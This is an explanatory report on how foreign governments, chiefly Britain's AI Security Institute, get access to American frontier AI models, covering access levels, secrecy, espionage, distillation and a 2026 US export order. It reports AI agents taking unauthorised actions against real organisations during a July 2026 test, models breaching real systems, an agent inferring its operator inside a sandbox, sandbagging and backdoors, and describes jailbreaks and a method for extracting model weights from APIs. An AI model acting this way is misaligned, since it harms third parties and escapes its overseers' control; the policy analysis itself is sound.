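# Foreign government access to frontier AI models: security, secrecy and jurisdiction

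## What foreign testers ask for and what developers fear

Foreign government access to frontier AI models means voluntary or compulsory arrangements under which officials of one country examine an AI model that a company in another country has built. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the companies that build them are American, but people, firms and ministries all over the world use them. A government in London or Brussels that wants to know what such a model can do therefore usually has to get access from a foreign company.

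Foreign testers and developers disagree about how much the developer should show. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model predicts text and carries out tasks well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer and train it to stop refusing requests. Most frontier developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model only through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests and returns answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls these models closed-weight.

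### Why test another country's model

Governments test AI models because some of the dangers extend beyond the developer's country. The most immediate is cyberattack. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability days after the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A second danger is that a model could coach an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. Such a model would be as useful to a customer abroad as to one at home, and an epidemic could spread across borders. A third is loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, for instance by hiding its abilities during a test or entering computers it was told to leave alone. Cavanaugh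 and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think headlines about AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to weaponise language models make Britain's early decision to set up a testing body look shrewd.

Taking the developer's word on all this is risky for a government, because the developer has a launch date to meet and its own tests may miss the same problems that the model's builders overlooked.

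### The levels of access

The simplest arrangement is black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot see what happens in between. Most outside evaluations use this kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Deep access means anything beyond black-box access.

Anyone with an account can test the public product, but only after the model has been released. Such tests show how the model behaves for ordinary users, for example whether a trick circulating online still gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that this access is not enough, because the product's guardrails hide what the model could do without them and limits on requests can leave testers with too few answers for sound statistics.

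Giving testers access to a private API before release lets them look for ways around the safeguards, which the developer can then fix before criminals find them. In practice, testers often get little time. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

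Testers can see abilities that refusals conceal when the safeguards are removed. If a tester asks the released model how to make a flu strain spread more easily, it refuses, and the tester cannot tell whether it could have answered. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, will answer, and a virologist can assess the answer. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, argues on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, that testers need the version without safeguards to find the upper bound of what the model can do, and the version with them to assess the risk that remains. Charnock and colleagues class the helpful-only version as black-box access because the tester sees only outputs. It makes more sense to count it as deep access, because it is much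 more dangerous than a preview. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

Testers also ask for access to the model's internal reasoning and its activations. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Activations are the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it works. Both can help a tester tell whether a model cannot do a task or is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. METR, an American evaluator, wrote that the set-up of its April 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. Unlike the written reasoning, activations do not depend on the model giving an honest account of itself, and researchers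 can search them for patterns associated with lying.

At about the same depth of access, a tester may get log-probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each next word is. They matter most for rare events. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who draws 1,000 answers has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 10%, of seeing it at least once. A tester with log-probabilities can add up the figures for the words in that answer and calculate the one-in-10,000 probability directly.

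Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on data the tester chooses, shows what others could turn the model into. Safety training may stop a model from discussing a subject without removing the knowledge, and brief further training on, say, laboratory protocols can make that knowledge accessible again. Charnock and colleagues think fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on dangerous ability than questioning does, and is especially valuable for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

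Source code covers the programs that train the model, run it, and screen its inputs and outputs. A tester who reads the code can check how a safeguard works instead of guessing from the model's behaviour. For example, the tester can see whether the filter for biological questions screens every request or skips those from business customers. Charnock and colleagues point out that scaffolding, the code that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can change performance significantly even when the model itself stays the same.

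A tester who has a copy of the weights can work independently of the developer. Many of the strongest techniques need gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the weights changed slightly. With its own copy, the tester can compute gradients for months without the developer seeing which weaknesses it is looking for. An agency studying how a model might attack its own country's power grid would value that privacy. But Charnock and colleagues say a developer can offer white-box techniques (those that use the full internals) through an API or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers. If they are right, a tester who gets a copy of the weights instead of supervised access to the internals gains independence and secrecy more than new kinds of measurement. That matters a great deal for the negotiations, because developers are more reluctant to give a copy of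 the weights than any other kind of access.

Access to the hosting infrastructure, the servers and control systems on which the model runs, lets a tester see how the model is used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a study of how to investigate AI incidents, lists some of the records that exist there: request logs, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and traces of an agent's actions. After an agent breaks into somebody's network, these records, unlike the model's weights, can show which commands it issued and in response to what request. The tester can also use the servers to check whether the public is getting the same model that the tester examined.

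The levels of access do not always nest, because a company can show its logs without showing its weights. The term "grey-box" is also used inconsistently, so two negotiators could agree on grey-box access and mean different things. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for access to logs and instructions without any view of the internals, while Charnock and colleagues use it for a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities.

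Testers also ask for time and information, which Charnock and colleagues distinguish from depth of access. Information, such as what the training data contained or what the company's own tests found, can take little effort to provide. OpenAI once simply attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. The European Commission has asked for much more. According to Uuk, a regulation the Commission drafted in March 2026 covers weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

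### Who does the testing

AISI is a British government body set up in November 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July 2026 that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office as the government broke up its science and technology department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model for testing and relies on developers' goodwill.

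The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It has legal power to test these models because Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access, including to source code, and fine a provider that fails to give it.

Article 92 does not mention ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, so it gives ENISA no right of its own to access a developer's model. ENISA depends on agreement for that access.

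The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is AISI's counterpart. It also tests by agreement, but it has a stronger position because the developers are American companies subject to American law.

CAISI's agreements show what developers will give their own government. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 Biden executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

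NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, sets out the terms in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings with evaluators from across government. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The announcement does not mention weights or source code, so even the home government's published arrangement falls well short of covering all the levels of access.

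An executive order of June 2026 opened a second channel, which the Federation of American Scientists describes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). National security agencies set a classified threshold for hacking ability. Participating developers give the government access to any model that crosses it for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners" outside government receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency, America's signals-intelligence service, helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation objects that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes.

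Outsiders can see little of the results of American tests, so an ally could not easily rely on them in place of its own testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the testing framework it finalised in August. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), also from the Associated Press, added that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s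 rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

### Four fears

Developers and their home governments give several reasons for limiting foreign testers' access. People often conflate these reasons in public debate, but they differ in who would do the harm and what would prevent it.

Leakage of secrets, which is mainly a developer's fear, means that confidential information passes from a tester to a competitor or the public, usually through carelessness or the ordinary movement of staff and knowledge. Some of the secrets are commercial. An evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and one who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Other secrets bear on security, since an attacker could follow a tester's notes on how to get round a filter. Charnock and colleagues think that leaks of proprietary information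 are unlikely, and that practices from other industries, such as non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically and audit trails of everything a tester does, can deal with most of the risk.

Espionage is deliberate theft on behalf of a state. The testing government might use its evaluators as cover, or a third country might break into the testing government's computers because they are less secure than the developer's. The thief would want the weights above all. Charnock and colleagues warn that even without a copy of the model, a determined evaluator could use activations and gradients to help recover parts of it, possibly including the weights. An audit trail may reveal the theft but cannot reverse it. The developer fears the harm to its business, and its home government also fears that a stolen model could give a rival state hacking tools it had hoped to keep from that state.

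Foreign law can force disclosure even when nobody has done anything wrong. After a developer signs an agreement with a testing institute, a court, a police force or another ministry of the same state may use a statute to demand more than the agreement allowed, possibly with an order to keep the demand secret. The order might go to the institute, which holds the files, or to the developer's staff in that country. A non-disclosure agreement gives weak protection, since a contract with one part of a state does not ordinarily stop its parliament from legislating or its courts from ordering disclosure. This fear is mostly the developer's, because the company may be able to obey one country's law only by breaking another's. The home government shares it when its own law restricts the material.

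Developers and their home governments both fear that giving one foreign government access will set a precedent. Even if British testing were perfectly secure, the developer would have shown that it can give a foreign state deep access, and it would need a reason to refuse a government that it trusts less but whose market it wants. Ten other countries have already set up bodies like AISI, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. Making the first arrangement more secure does not remove the precedent, and may even make the next request harder to refuse, because the developer loses its obvious excuse. Developers worry because each new request takes staff time and weakens their bargaining power, while home governments care which countries are asking.

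A developer and its home government can also want opposite things. The developer has reasons to welcome a competent foreign tester, who may find faults that the company missed and whose approval may reassure customers and regulators abroad. The government gains less from that and may prefer to see a model's dangerous abilities first. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, which delayed access by 17 days. In other cases the company is more protective than the government. It would strongly object if a close ally with its own national AI champion learned how large a model was or how the company filtered the training data, while officials in Washington might not mind.

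### The state that depends on models it cannot examine

The countries that use the models have interests that weigh against these fears. In *Locked in*, a paper published by the British think tank IPPR in November 2026, Powell, Prakash and Jung describe the position of a state that relies on American frontier models. They consider it a realistic possibility that critical systems get cut off, that the economic gains flow overseas, and that Britain is unable to regulate a dangerous technology on its own terms. They doubt that Britain alone could control a chokepoint in the technology, and recommend that it manage its dependence together with other middle powers.

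Testing addresses only part of this. A hospital system that has passed every test still stops working if the supplier withdraws it, and access to the weights for evaluation does not move the profits to Britain. Testing does give a government its own evidence about whether to let a model into a hospital or a grid control room, and on what conditions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make a similar case for critical national infrastructure. They expect some of it to need "sovereign assurance", meaning evaluation to a high standard by domestic firms.

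The dependent state also fears espionage. A foreign model might contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, that the supplier or its government put there. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors. A government worried about this therefore has a reason to ask for deep access, which no number of extra API queries can replace.

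## What Britain's AI Security Institute can learn from testing a model

Britain was the first country to get a promise of early access from the frontier developers, and AISI has been testing foreign companies' models ever since. The information that could leak from AISI depends on what those companies have shown it.

### From a promise to working agreements

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. All three agreed to let the British government test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced in June that Britain would get "early or priority access". The government and the companies had negotiated that wording without settling what it meant in practice. Officials did not know whether they would receive the model weights, perhaps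 to run on government hardware secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets, or only remote access to a model on the company's servers.

British officials asked AI companies for their models' weights, and the companies refused. Giving the weights to one government would lead many others, democratic or not, to ask for them too. A chat interface soon proved to be enough for the tests Britain had in mind, so officials dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

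The officials, for their part, worried that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. Under the compromise, the companies would keep no logs of AISI's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, AISI's staff would put no classified information into the models. They use stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. Without logs, the developer loses the audit trail that Charnock and colleagues count among the main protections against a careless or dishonest tester.

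The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 made the private promise public, but in vague terms. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the summit, names companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They recognised the importance of working with governments to test new models before and after release, but none undertook to show a particular model to a particular government. The statement also makes each government responsible for outside evaluation of models developed in its own country, working with other governments "as appropriate". An American company could reasonably read that as a reason to deal with the US government first.

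In the spring of 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with AISI before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. Others at the labs mentioned the risks of leaking intellectual property and delaying releases.

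The Center for AI Safety took this as a strong sign that companies would break safety commitments that interfered with their business. Some readers replied that the companies may never have made a specific commitment. The Bletchley text supports their view, although TIME's account of the Downing Street meeting suggests that three of the companies had promised more in private.

By the end of 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models before their release. Its list of publications includes evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, and it conducted both with its American counterpart. Both companies acknowledged the tests in the documents they published with the models. A year later, AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

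UK ministers meanwhile signed memorandums with the three companies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues an existing research collaboration with AISI. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says that the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind promised the most, agreeing in the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" for 36 months. All three memorandums state that they are not legally binding.

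The relationship was closest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. Early access stopped that September at the White House's request, and British ministers announced in October that they had secured it again (Stan, 2026, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

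### What AISI receives

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of AISI's access. Both are mainly about tests of safeguards, in which AISI's staff act as attackers.

From May 2025, AISI attacked the protections against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the chain of thought of the monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could examine the others one at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability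 reports.

Anthropic's main defence is a set of classifiers, programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. AISI and CAISI tested several early versions, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, along with details of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known vulnerabilities, and the specific requests its policy prohibits. It also let the testers see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Those scores help an attacker a great deal, because a refusal alone doesn't show how close an attempt came to succeeding. If a new wording lowers the score from, say, 0.97 to 0.91, the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it.

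AISI confirmed both accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, where it acknowledged receiving non-public tools and details of safeguards. It has also had access to early versions of models for other purposes. In November 2025 it published tests of whether Anthropic's models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would act against their users' intentions.

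None of these accounts mentions weights, source code or training data. The Star adds that AISI's researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained. AISI therefore knows much more about how the companies guard their models than about how they build them. In early 2025 TIME reported that AISI lacked the infrastructure and expertise to examine weights, but Irving said it would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

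### Who controls publication

AISI chooses what it publishes, within limits it has accepted. In an early description of its methods, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would release "a select portion" of its results and restrict proprietary, sensitive and national security information. By the end of 2025 it had shared its findings mainly within government and with the companies. It often does not disclose whether a company acted on them.

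Private testers have less freedom. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from their contracts, which require OpenAI's written approval before testers publish and treat anything an unreleased model produces as confidential. OpenAI lists its work with AISI separately and does not say that AISI has signed the same terms. A veto would let OpenAI hold up a government's warning to the public. Without one, OpenAI would have to rely on AISI's judgement about what counts as proprietary to protect its secrets.

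A company has influence even without a veto, because AISI needs its goodwill to get access to the next model. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this is hard to avoid when access is voluntary.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Theft of the weights would do the most damage, and a hostile state or criminal group would gain the most from it. A thief would need a copy of the weights or a way into the servers that hold them. Nothing published about AISI's access suggests that it has ever held a frontier developer's weights, so a break-in at its offices would probably not expose any. Stolen login details could let a thief use a helpful-only model, but only until the developer closed the account.

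Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, needs much less access and usually benefits a rival developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies mainly targeted Claude's coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks.

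Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

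These figures come from Anthropic and measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Developers commonly and legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, placed it in a long debate over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Still, Anthropic gave specific grounds for blaming each company, including request data that it traced to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

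No government tester appears in that account. The three companies got what they wanted through the public product, so a ban on foreign testing would not have stopped them. A tester's files could still be worth stealing if they contained a model's full reasoning. DeepSeek had to prompt Claude to write out reasoning step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. The only reasoning traces on OpenAI's list for AISI came from the safety monitors, and those traces would be less useful to someone copying the main model.

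### Architecture and training methods

A rival would also like to know how large a model is, how its parts fit together and how the company trained it. It could infer some of this from the numbers behind the model's answers. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using the ordinary commercial APIs of the time.

Their method relies on the last step of a language model's calculation. The model holds its internal state as a list of *d* numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a large matrix *W* to get a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary:

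*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while *d*, the width of the model, is only a few thousand. Each list of scores is as long as the vocabulary, but the lists can vary in only *d* independent directions. An attacker who collects more than *d* lists can find *d* by counting those directions. With further algebra, the attacker can recover *W* itself, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

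Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 extracting this matrix from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, which revealed their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo. The APIs did not return full lists of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them by artificially raising the scores of chosen words and reading the returned log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. The attack recovered one layer out of many and revealed nothing about the training data or methods. Today it is mainly a reason for developers to be careful about giving testers log-probabilities, which do not appear on either company's list of what AISI received. Training methods are harder still to infer from outputs, and AISI does not get them directly.

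### When the finding is the secret

Any tester with early access learns roughly how good a model is and when it will come out. A competitor could use that to time its own launch, and an investor could trade on it. The sums are large. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion in May 2026. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early backer of Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined AISI. There is no documented case of anyone at AISI passing on a release date or trading on a result.

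Some findings are sensitive for security reasons rather than commercial ones. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before publishing it. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cyber agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the United States. Even without technical details, the price of Bitcoin fell sharply after the news, according to the news site Bloomingbit.

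Anthropic had treated an earlier discovery differently. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two improved attacks. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could explain them in full. The December weaknesses concern algorithms that people rely on now, and just learning which algorithm was weak could save an attacker years of work on sound ones.

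If a foreign institute had been testing the same unreleased models, it might have found the same weaknesses, and one careless remark could have revealed them. The US government therefore has a reason to want such findings first, even if it trusts British testers. But Britain's banks and ministries use the same cryptography, and according to the public record, the British government learned of the problem because the US government chose to share it. A British official could see that as a good argument for earlier access.

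### Jailbreaks and software flaws

The most dangerous information AISI holds is probably its working attacks on safeguards. Finding them is part of its job, and its access is well suited to that work. Criminals and hostile states would gain most from a leak of these attacks, because a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's protections, works on the product everyone can already use.

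AISI has found many such attacks. In December 2025 the UK government reported that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. In the spring of 2026 AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A New York Times reporter also watched the team extract a recipe for anthrax from a model that the newspaper agreed not to name.

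Companies can limit the damage from a leaked jailbreak by fixing the fault. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them in one business day. Other faults take longer to fix. One of the attacks that government testers found on Anthropic's classifiers led the company to restructure its safeguards. A leaked description of how the safeguards work would keep helping attackers even after the company had patched every leaked jailbreak.

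No leak of AISI's unpublished attacks has come to light. AISI does publish some techniques, however. In February 2026, for example, it released an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Publication can also worry a developer, although it helps other companies prepare.

### Staff who leave

People who change jobs take what they know with them. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its staff describe the work as a "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. It pays up to £145,000 a year below the senior leadership, and many of its employees gave up packages worth millions. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, was founding an AI startup in San Francisco by the time he spoke to CEPA, an American think tank.

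None of this is evidence that anyone has taken confidential information out of the institute. A departing tester could tell a new employer how several competitors' safeguards compare, something few people inside any one company know. Developers already face the risk that an engineer who moves directly to another developer can take more valuable knowledge of how to train the model.

### Is the government tester the weak point?

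A developer may say that its own security is strong and a foreign ministry's is not. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for judging security. It defines five levels according to the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| RAND level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
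| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Two incidents in October 2026 show that developers have trouble with attackers well below the top of this scale. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The other incident involved an alleged insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) described the arrest of an engineer accused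 of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Neither company found that anyone had reached its weights, and a company can guard its weights much better than its payroll, so we can't use these incidents to place either company on RAND's scale. But the incidents show that commercial plans and internal discussions, which developers fear a tester might leak, can also leak from the developers themselves.

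AISI had a serious failure of its own from 25 to 28 July 2026, when AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test of hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had access to the open internet and that some safety filters were off. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when it detected "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to a passage of its technical report quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026).

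Published accounts of the incident do not mention any loss of a developer's secrets. But this activity began three days before the data transfers revealed it, which is a bad sign for AISI's security because a thief might have gone unnoticed for as long. In an exercise published in April, AISI had already found that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments could work out which organisation was running it and infer a human operator's identity. AISI changed its security after the July incident and said in October that work remained. Limits on what can leave a test environment would directly address this weakness.

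The developers did no better that summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Unlike the attempts from AISI's systems, all of these intrusions succeeded.

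There is no public record of a British or American government evaluator leaking a developer's weights, code or trade secrets. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because AISI has existed for only three years, much of its work is confidential, and a competent spy would try to leave no trace. If a leak did happen, a lawsuit could at best bring compensation.

Giving AISI a copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft even if AISI is more secure than the developer. Suppose the chance that a developer loses its weights in a given year is *p*, and the chance that a tester with its own copy loses them is *q*. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is *p* + *q* − *pq*. With invented figures of 5% for the developer and 1% for the tester, the tester's copy raises the total risk from 5% to 5.95%, even though the tester is five times as secure. This is why RAND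 advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. A developer can therefore refuse to give AISI a copy without claiming that AISI is careless. It has little reason to refuse access through an API on the same grounds, because an API creates no second copy of the weights.

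## The American order of June 2026 barring foreigners from Anthropic's models

A developer's home government may object to foreign testers using a model through an API, even if the developer is willing. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days and was the first American export control on particular AI models.

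### From voluntary review to compulsory order

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order on early government access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers take part voluntarily. Officials must protect the developers' secrets during a review, and they work with the developers to choose the trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the scheme authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The clause did not affect older laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

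Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers helped to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government had approved the release.

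Within three days the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had bypassed those safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company said the officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

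At 5.21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to export either model anywhere, or to let any foreign national use one, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, because it made no distinction between allies and adversaries, the AISI staff who had just helped to test Fable 5.

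Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, pointed out that people register for an AI service with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. The order also could not stop an American from forwarding a model's answers to a foreigner.

### The dispute over the reasons

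Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Officials had described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

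In his letter, Lutnick threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The general reason he gave was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. That risk could justify some limits on users in friendly countries, since an adversary can buy access through intermediaries, as the Chinese companies that distilled Claude did. It is a weaker reason for barring a British official whose identity Anthropic already knew.

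Other officials blamed the company's conduct. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak had made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and told FOX Business that its response had damaged trust. Sources close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been away at a wellness retreat.

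Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration as the jailbreak. If so, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep that ability from Chinese intelligence. The government may have feared that the same weakness would expose much more. Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the reported technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and that researchers at CAISI agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

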